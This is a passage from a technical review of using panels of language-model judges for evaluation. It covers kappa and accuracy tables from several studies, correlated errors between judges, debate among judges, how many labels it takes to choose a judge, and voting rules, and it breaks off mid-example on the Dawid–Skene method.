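| Dataset | Answers from | Best judge (kappa) | Panel (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.79 |
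| HotpotQA | Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The panel beat the best judge in five comparisons, tied in two and lost in two. But each comparison used 100 answers, so the differences amount to a few verdicts. For Mistral's HotpotQA answers, the kappas imply that the panel disagreed with the students on one answer and the best judge disagreed with them on two. Kappa exaggerates such gaps when nearly all answers are correct, as 91% of these were. The paper says that combining judges "significantly" improves reliability. Its main example is the panel's 0.79 on the first row, where Llama alone reached 0.77.

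Search engine developers need labels showing how relevant a passage is to a query. In *JudgeBlender*, Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) asked small open models to supply them. The test set had 4,423 labels from human experts, covering 25 queries, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The panel consisted of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3 8B, each with a different prompt. The team combined the models' grades by averaging and by majority vote with four different ways of breaking ties.

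Llama was the best single judge, with a kappa of 0.245, ahead of Gemma at 0.188 and Mistral at 0.083. All five rules for combining them scored higher, between 0.250 and 0.262, so adding two much weaker judges did help here. The gain was small, though, and the highest kappa came from breaking ties at random, which suggests that the differences between the rules are mostly noise. Even the best panel was far below 0.6, which is moderate agreement by the paper's own standard.

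Whether the panel beat the large judges depends on the measure. Its best kappa was above the 0.252 of GPT-4o, the best large judge in the test. But on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can also account for how far apart two grades are, GPT-4 scored 0.488 with an established prompt, while the panel scored at most 0.483 and Llama alone 0.467. Rahmani and colleagues also tried a panel of one model, Llama, with three prompts. Its kappa ranged from 0.202 to 0.244, compared with 0.237 for the best prompt alone. The gain was therefore smaller, and two of the five combinations did worse than that prompt.

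The largest gains by a panel over its best member come from tests on German law exams. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models grade 71 criminal law and 16 public law scripts on the German scale from 0 to 18. They measured agreement with the examiners by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. Unlike many studies of panels, they always used the best member as the baseline. The figures below are for prompts that included a sample solution and a grading rubric.

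| Grader | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the larger-model panel | 0.453 | 0.790 |
| Larger-model panel, median grade | 0.467 | 0.881 |
| Best member of the smaller-model panel | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Smaller-model panel, lowest grade | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.599 | 0.911 |

The smaller panel gained 0.15 in criminal law, far more than the question-answering studies found. It used the lowest of three grades, while the median worked better for the larger panel. An evaluator would have needed the examiners' grades to know which rule to use. Taking the lowest grade probably helps when the panel members are too generous, in which case some of the gain comes from correcting a shared bias rather than from pooling opinions. The public law gains are based on 16 scripts. GPT-5 alone beat both panels in both subjects, so it was the better choice here if privacy and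 price allowed an outside judge.

Panels seem to help most when their members are weak judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had models rate debate speeches and then combined judges of similar quality. A panel of three weak judges gained about 5 points, while combining strong judges had no effect.

### Ten panels of small judges

The most precise test of panels against their best member is by Laddha and colleagues (June 2026). They tested 16 small judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and a chatbot's solution. A program supplied the ground truth by comparing the chatbot's final answer with the correct one, so the team needed no human labels and could collect 64,824 judgments for each judge configuration.

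Among the ten possible panels of three drawn from the five most accurate judges, the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. That difference is about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, and half the standard error of a single accuracy figure.

| Panel | Accuracy | Its best member |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 89.61% | 89.55% |
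| Phi-4, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning | 89.56% | 89.55% |
| Phi-4, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B | 89.56% | 89.55% |
| Phi-4, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 89.30% | 89.55% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 89.27% | 89.51% |
| Phi-4, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning | 89.18% | 89.55% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning | 89.18% | 89.51% |
| Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.91% | 89.51% |
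| Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.87% | 89.55% |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.82% | 88.96% |

Again, the panels were slightly more accurate on average than the five individual judges (89.2% compared with 89.0%), but seven of the ten panels were less accurate than their own best member.

If the members of the top panel had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the judges share most of their mistakes, and the scores on individual datasets fit that conclusion. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, all five judges scored between 87.8% and 88.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, they all scored between 79.3% and 79.8%.

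It is odd that five judges who can see the correct answer all fail on the same 12% of easy multiple-choice questions. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the ground truth, since, according to the paper, the program may misclassify a small fraction of problems. Such faults limit how high any judge can score, so the test may somewhat underrate both panels and good single judges.

Other recent work also finds little or no gain over the best single judge. Kohli's panel of nine did not meaningfully beat its best member, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury that was clearly better than the best single judge. Adding votes from the same model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one, three and five votes from the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% on a test of instruction following.

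### Debate among judges

If judges make different mistakes, letting them discuss an item might work better than counting their votes. Laddha and colleagues tested this with three judges that first give separate verdicts. If they disagree, each reads the others' arguments, criticises them and may revise its own verdict, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, the majority decides.

Every debate was less accurate than its best participant alone. In five debates, the participants were three copies of one model that differed only in how much randomness they used. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for a single copy, and three copies of Phi-4-mini reached 86.92%, compared with 87.61%. Weak partners cannot explain these drops in accuracy, because all three participants were the same model.

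Debates between different models scored further below their best participant. Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B together reached 84.52%, 3.3 points below Qwen3-4B alone but slightly above the three models' average of 83.6%.

The losses come from items on which the judges initially disagree. In the Qwen3-4B debate, a judge that had the right verdict abandoned it in 35–40% of these cases after reading the opposing arguments. The paper suggests that when a verdict is simply right or wrong, judges have little to exchange except confidence, and a confident wrong argument can be persuasive. It tests only one debate procedure, on questions with a known answer, and cites earlier work in which debate helped with open-ended evaluation.

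### A panel as insurance

All these comparisons with the best member assume that the evaluator knows which judge is best. Identifying it requires labelled items, and an evaluator without them may pick a bad judge. Reputation is not a safe guide. In 2024 most people would have picked GPT-4, which was a worse judge on Natural Questions and TriviaQA than all three of the cheap models in the panel.

Verga and colleagues make this argument, noting that the panel did well throughout, while no single judge was always best. Over the five question-answering datasets, the panel's average kappa was 0.861. An evaluator who used one member for all five would have averaged 0.853 with Haiku, 0.844 with Command R or 0.818 with GPT-3.5. Knowing in advance which member was best for each dataset would have raised the average only to 0.862.

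Badshah and Sajjad's nine comparisons favour the panel even more. It averaged 0.859, compared with 0.826 for Mistral, 0.812 for Llama and 0.757 for GPT-3.5. Picking the best single judge for each comparison would have given 0.850, but that figure slightly overstates how good the single judges are, because with only 100 answers the top score is partly luck.

A panel can be less accurate than its best member. The loss is small when the members are about equally good, but it can be large when most of them are bad at the task. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B are excellent judges of mathematics, but when Laddha and colleagues asked for quick verdicts on HellaSwag, they were right only 55% and 56% of the time, respectively, while Phi-4 was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, a panel of these three would be right about 70% of the time. That is better than the 64% expected from picking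 one at random, but more than nine points worse than Phi-4 alone.

A large panel can also be less accurate than a few of its best judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, collected the verdicts of 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers with a known better one. A plain majority of all 38 was right on 70.4% of pairs. Li then used half of the pairs to choose the three most accurate judges. On the other half, those three were right 80.3% of the time, with more accurate judges getting more weight. Weighting all 38 in the same way gave 73.9%, so most of the improvement came from leaving out the weak judges.

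### How many labels it takes to find the best judge

If labels are expensive, insurance may still be worth its price. But the number an evaluator needs is often modest. Suppose two judges return "correct" or "incorrect", and they disagree on a share *q* of items. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If one judge is more accurate by *d*, then over *n* randomly chosen labelled items it leads by *nd* right verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n(q-d^2)}$. The better judge comes out ahead about 95% of the time if its average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

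$$n \approx 2.7\,\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}$$

The table assumes that the judges disagree on 15% of items. The last column is the chance of picking the worse judge multiplied by the accuracy lost in that case.

| Gap in accuracy | Labels for a 95% chance of picking the better judge | Chance with 100 labels | Average loss with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 38 | 99.6% | 0.04 points |
| 5 points | 160 | 90% | 0.5 points |
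| 2 points | about 1,000 | 70% | 0.6 points |
| 1 point | about 4,100 | 60% | 0.4 points |

Telling two similarly good judges apart takes thousands of labels, but the choice between them hardly matters. In this example, the average loss from choosing with 100 labels stays below 0.7 points, whatever the gap between the judges. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B differ by 0.04 points in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, so an evaluator doesn't need to know which is better. The chance of a wrong choice rises with more than two candidates, so an evaluator comparing ten judges should label more items.

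Labelling only the disagreements saves much work, because items on which two judges agree don't help to determine which is better. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, had to choose between a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge. The two disagreed on 252 of 3,000 responses. One author labelled all 252 without seeing the verdicts, and sided with DeepSeek three times out of five. The author also labelled 252 responses on which the judges agreed, to estimate each judge's overall accuracy, which came to 91.4% for DeepSeek and 90.0% for Claude. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 1,160 random labels to detect that gap reliably, but only the 97 or so disagreements among them would affect the choice.

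### When the best judge changes with the task

A judge chosen using labels from one task may be the wrong choice for another. Laddha and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the 13 judges that gave quick verdicts on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, at 97.7%. On WinoGrande, where the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy was only 71.4%, compared with 93.9% for Phi-4. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length before answering, its accuracy on WinoGrande rose to 94.6%, so the best choice also depends on a judge's settings.

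The ranking of judges changes again when they give ratings instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. Phi-4 was the best judge of correctness and also agreed best with people who had rated summaries. But on MT-Bench conversations it came ninth of 16, with a rank correlation of 0.22, while Phi-4-Reasoning came first with 0.57. The MT-Bench comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only 80 conversations and the reference scores came from two large models instead of people.

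An evaluator with many tasks therefore needs labels for each of them. At 100 labels per task, 20 tasks would take 2,000, and the work would start again whenever a better judge came out. A panel is most attractive in this situation because it protects against choosing a poor judge, provided that most of its members are competent at every task. For example, a panel of mathematics specialists would not give this protection on questions about pronouns.

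Checking that condition or improving the panel also requires labels. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges from a pool of 32 and swapped up to two members. This raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points, even though the added judges ranked only between 15th and 32nd individually. They helped because the strong judges they replaced had mostly duplicated other members' votes. The search used human labels to compare panels, and an evaluator with those labels can also find the best single judge and check whether the panel beats it.

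An evaluator with enough labels may also want to know how likely each verdict is to be right. Li used the labelled half of each dataset to turn the votes into probabilities, so that verdicts given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The full panel of 38 JudgeBench judges produced better probabilities than the best three or five judges, even though the smaller panels' verdicts were more accurate. A weak judge's dissent can be a useful sign that an item is hard, even when it is a poor reason to change the verdict. The full panel's advantage held in tests with as few as 20 labelled pairs.

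## How many independent votes real panels contain

Judges on a panel tend to be wrong about the same items, which is why most of the panels described above gained little over their best judge. Researchers have measured this overlap by estimating how many independent votes a panel contains, but the estimate depends on what they count as an error. Where people disagree about the right answer, a judgment counted as an error may be one that many of them would accept.

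### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli tested nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four datasets come from ChaosNLI, a collection of language questions with 100 human labels each. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the model reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "The man is a professional musician". It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the model picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. The most common human label counts as the correct answer.

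Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, split equally among those with low, moderate and high human disagreement. Labelling sentences is only a proxy for grading chatbots, so Kohli added 1,000 items from RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers and each item has a predetermined correct choice.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
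| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and was 2.5 to 6.5 points behind the best member on the other datasets. It still beat its members' average accuracy, which was 67.5% on MNLI. The best judge changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench but scored 68.3% on MNLI, below both Qwen3-32B and the panel.

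Most of the effective votes came from the first few judges. On MNLI, panels of three averaged 1.7 effective votes, panels of five averaged 2.0, and the full panel of nine had 2.2. Extra judges could also lower accuracy. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone made the MNLI panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was only the fifth most accurate judge. Its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude's and 0.52 with GPT-4o's, so the three often chose the same wrong label.

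All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

### Companies, prompts and voting rules

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which was 0.39 on MNLI, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. However, only two of the 36 pairs came from the same company, so this panel provides little evidence about company effects in general.

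*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more pairs of models, with 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random from the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. Some matching above that rate is expected, though, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. A faulty answer key would also mark several good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

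The same paper estimates that two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 14 points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger. The most accurate judges, which an evaluator would most like to combine, are therefore likely to overlap the most.

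Li and colleagues compared 2,000 random nine-judge panels with 2,000 nine-judge panels that had at most one judge per company. The second group's errors were about 2% more diverse on SNLI and AlphaNLI and no more diverse on MNLI. Choosing judges from different companies is a reasonable starting point, but an evaluator cannot assume that their models make different mistakes.

When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the models' output, the MNLI panel still had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Another possibility is that careful reasoning leads the models away from the quick impressions that many annotators gave.

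Kohli also tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The other two methods need human labels. One weights judges by their accuracy, and the other chooses weights that offset correlated errors. Kohli always tested the weights on items other than those used to learn them.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
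|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

None of the rules was reliably better than a simple majority. Correlation weights gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The last row shows that giving all the weight to the best judge would have gained 6.5 points on SNLI, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can make up for correlated judges is too strong. Weighting by accuracy missed this gain because it gives similar weights to judges with similar accuracies.

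### What the simulated independent panel assumes

Kohli reports that the panels were 7 to 22 points less accurate than simulated panels of independent judges. For the ChaosNLI datasets, the simulation first sorts the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed. Within each group, it records how often each judge gives each label when the human label is, say, "entailment". It then draws a vote for each judge from these frequencies, separately from the other judges, and takes the majority. It repeats this draw 10,000 times for each item.

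| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Real panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Gap in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The three groups control for the fact that all judges do worse on hard items. On MNLI, three groups explain only 6.8% of the gap, and ten explain 13.5%. With ten groups, 66% to 87% of the gap remains, depending on the dataset. Kohli takes this as evidence that the judges share errors for reasons other than difficulty.

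But the items are grouped by how hard they are for people. If 95 of 100 people agree on an item, it counts as easy even if a misleading word leads every model to the wrong answer. Within a group, the simulation gives a judge the same chance of being right on every item with the same human label, which makes the independent panel look too good.

Suppose each of nine judges is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of a group's items and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%, and their votes on any given item are independent. The majority is then right on about 75% of items, because it nearly always gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong. A simulation that uses only the 70% average predicts 90%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from differences in difficulty among items in the same group.

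The reported gap therefore measures how much accuracy the panel loses on items that mislead most of its members. That loss is real, but choosing other models might not recover it, since the same items may mislead them too. The comparison with the best single judge is more useful in practice, and it doesn't depend on the simulation.

### Mistakes and second readings

Many of the items have no clear right answer. On MNLI, at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 items. Li and colleagues sampled the same dataset in the same way, and their figures imply that two randomly chosen people give the same label only 55% of the time, compared with 66% for SNLI and 83% for AlphaNLI.

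All nine of Kohli's judges missed the human label on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and only five were in the third where they disagreed least. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so many of these verdicts are better described as minority readings than as mistakes.

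Ambiguous items also lower the number of effective votes. Kohli drew ten people's labels at random for each item and applied the same formula to them. Although these people voted separately, they had only 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three datasets, because everyone is more likely to differ from the majority on an ambiguous item and the formula treats this as correlation. For nine people, the formula would give about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, so more than half of the drop from nine votes to about two would appear even if the voters were people.

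The rest of the drop suggests that the models do share real errors. On the 179 clearest MNLI items, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had even fewer on RewardBench, where the right answer doesn't depend on a vote among annotators. All nine judges leaned towards whichever answer came first. Kohli randomised the order, but asking about each pair in both orders might have removed some of the shared errors.

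A single human label doesn't show whether people disagree or find several answers acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Most rating tasks still make people choose one.

Suppose 100 people must say whether each of two comments is toxic, and 60 say "yes" both times. For the first comment, 60 people think only "yes" is reasonable and 40 think only "no" is. For the second, all 100 think both answers are reasonable, and 60 happen to choose "yes". The share of people who say "yes" is

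$$y = a + bc$$

where *a* is the share who accept only "yes", *b* is the share who accept both answers, and *c* is the chance that someone who accepts both will choose "yes". This gives 0.6 for both comments, since *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0 for the first, while *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.6 for the second. The human label is "yes" each time, so a judge that answers "no" gets two errors. But 40 people would accept its answer to the first comment, and everyone would accept its answer to the second.

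An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes a way to keep this information. Raters give a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable. Without response sets, an evaluator may choose the wrong judge. For the second comment, one judge might rate both answers as reasonable but answer "no" when it has to pick one, while another rates only "yes" as reasonable. The single label favours the second judge, although the first is closer to how people read the comment. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with single labels could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

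Panels can have the same problem. If several judges resolve doubtful cases one way and people tend to resolve them another, the judges will appear to share errors. Kohli's results suggest this may happen. Humans labeled only 16.5% of MNLI items "contradiction", but the panel chose that label for about half of the 51 items that every judge missed.

### Thirty-two judges and the whole spread of labels

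Li and colleagues kept all 100 human labels for each item instead of reducing them to one. They had 32 models from ten companies label 1,000 items from each ChaosNLI dataset, then compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did.

Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. The squared distance between two sets of shares is the sum of the squared differences. One randomly chosen person puts 100% on one label, and the expected squared distance from the full group is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. For the average of *m* randomly chosen people, it is 0.54/*m*. If all 32 judges choose the first label, the panel is perfectly accurate against the most common human label, but its squared distance from the full group is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. It therefore represents human opinion about as well as 0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1 randomly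 chosen people would.

The team also measured diversity as the number of randomly chosen people who would deviate from the human shares in equally varied ways. As a check, they had 32 judges, not all of them the same models, label 1,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset as toxic or not.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, judged against one label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
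| People who would match the spread of labels equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| People whose deviations would be equally diverse | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The 32 judges are worth between about 1.5 and 6.5 people, depending on the target. The second row applies to an evaluator who wants to know how opinion divides. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the ChaosNLI panels had already reached 94% to 96% of the estimated limit for a panel of unlimited size. Some of the shortfall comes from asking every judge for its single best answer. As the example shows, even 32 judges that always pick the most common human label represent a divided group poorly.

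The diversity figures are higher, but a diverse panel can still represent people badly if its members' individual judgments are far from people's. Among panels of the same size, the rank correlation between diversity and closeness to the human shares was only 0.22 to 0.42 on AlphaNLI, compared with at least 0.96 on MNLI.

If the evaluator only needs the most common label, the large panel again offers little over a single judge. Its majority vote was right on 68.6%, 86.5% and 93.0% of items on the three ChaosNLI datasets, while the best single judges reached 72.0%, 85.3% and 93.5%. The panel was more accurate only on SNLI, by 1.2 points, and it needed 32 times as many calls.

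### Agreement with each other and with people

Evaluators often treat agreement among judges as a sign that the verdicts are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages on health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five models rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

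| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

Task quality concerns requirements that a rater can check, while the paper classes the other two criteria as subjective. On those two, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the judges agreed much less with people.

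Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this. If judges and people were measuring the same quality, each with independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the judge-judge and person-person correlations. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.36, but the actual correlation is 0.21, so the judges must share something that people do not. The gap is smaller for task quality, where the expected correlation is 0.50 and the actual one is 0.42.

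Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether averaging the judges' scores would help. They held out one of the three people, then compared that person, each single judge and the panel with the mean of the other two people. The paper reports the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
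| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The paper emphasises that, on the subjective criteria, even an unlimited panel of such judges would not quite match one person. But averaging five judges closed most of the gap. A panel can therefore be well worth using when single judges are noisy, even though agreement among its members is a poor guide to its accuracy.

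Judges can also agree on a ranking while all being too strict. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on cases from a South African hospital. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the models' diagnoses against those of specialists on a scale from 1 to 5. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.92, but their scores were about one point lower than those from panels of specialists. The team needed 330 human scores to correct this.

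The jury was still useful for telling better diagnoses from worse ones. Its scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second panel of specialists, although that panel rescored only 30 cases. The correction did not change the order of the models much, but it narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 29% to 13%.

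Other medical judges were too lenient. The four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) approved 14 to 32 percentage points more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, on a sample of 50. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient. *DistressBench* (2026) checked for such errors by comparing candidate panels with clinicians' labels.

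Judges can even err in opposite directions on the same task. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five judges with physicians on 6,853 verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians said "met" in 77% of cases. GPT-5 said it nearly 19 percentage points less often, while the largest open models said it more often. An evaluator who wants to mix strict and lenient judges needs human labels to identify them.

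### Choosing members that err differently

If strong judges make the same mistakes, the most accurate judges may not form the most accurate panel. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges from their 32, on all four datasets. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate judges. The swaps of up to two members described earlier raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points and diversity by 25% to 56%.

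However, the team measured these gains on the same items they had used to choose the panels. A gain of 0.10 points is one item in 1,000. If two panels differ in correctness on 4% of 1,000 items, chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With thousands of panels to choose from, some will look better by luck.

A later round of data collection supports this caution. With six of the 32 models replaced and nearly all the ChaosNLI items included, swapping two panel members raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, or about four items at most. When the team ran the new set of models on the original MNLI sample, no panel of five was more accurate than the five best judges. Strong evidence shows that strong judges duplicate one another, but the team also chose and measured panels on the same items in these tests, so the gains in accuracy remain unproven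 on new items.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, did use separate items. Their models decided whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, which is close to what a judge does without a reference. The team first proves that the *k* most accurate models are the best choice if errors are independent. They then describe shared errors by giving each model a hidden score on every item, part of which is common to all models. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If each model has accuracy *α*, and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of even an unlimited panel cannot fall below

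$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.55, which was the average in their medical test, the limit is 12.8%. The hidden scores' correlation is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so an evaluator cannot put the latter into this formula.

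One method for choosing a panel starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model whose verdicts give the most information about the right answer beyond what the current members' verdicts provide. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, this method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. When models were picked by accuracy alone, the first four were all from OpenAI.

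The team chose panels using 80% of the statements and tested them on the remaining 20%, over five random splits. On MedMCQA, the chosen panel of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the chosen panel of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. Choosing members for their different errors therefore reduced errors on new items too, but by less than one percentage point.

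The gain over a single model was similar. In one MedMCQA run, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9%, and adding four more models lowered it by roughly half a percentage point. Choosing those four required about 6,700 labelled statements and every candidate's verdict on each. A rule that mainly avoided models with similar verdicts did worse. It added two models that were only 66% to 67% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

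Evaluators with fewer labels can compare whole panels directly. *DistressBench*, a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, compared 455 panels of three judges on 75 tasks that three clinicians had labelled. The best panel combined Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average kappa with the individual clinicians was 0.732, compared with 0.640 between the clinicians. Because a majority of three is less noisy than one person, the paper does not conclude that the panel is more expert than the clinicians. The panel's kappa is probably also somewhat too high, because the panel was chosen on the same 75 tasks. Choosing it on some tasks and measuring its kappa on the others would have given a fairer estimate.

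## Weighted, robust and veto rules

Evaluators who cannot find judges that err differently can still change how they combine the verdicts. A simple majority vote works well when the judges are equally accurate and err independently, and when a wrong acceptance is as harmful as a wrong rejection. A mean works well when the judges' errors scatter evenly around the true score. Real panels often don't meet these conditions, and each rule below relaxes at least one of them.

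### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Weighting judges by accuracy normally requires human labels. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both the judges' error rates and the right answers from the votes alone. Suppose five judges each mark ten outputs as 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect".

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
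| Judge A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
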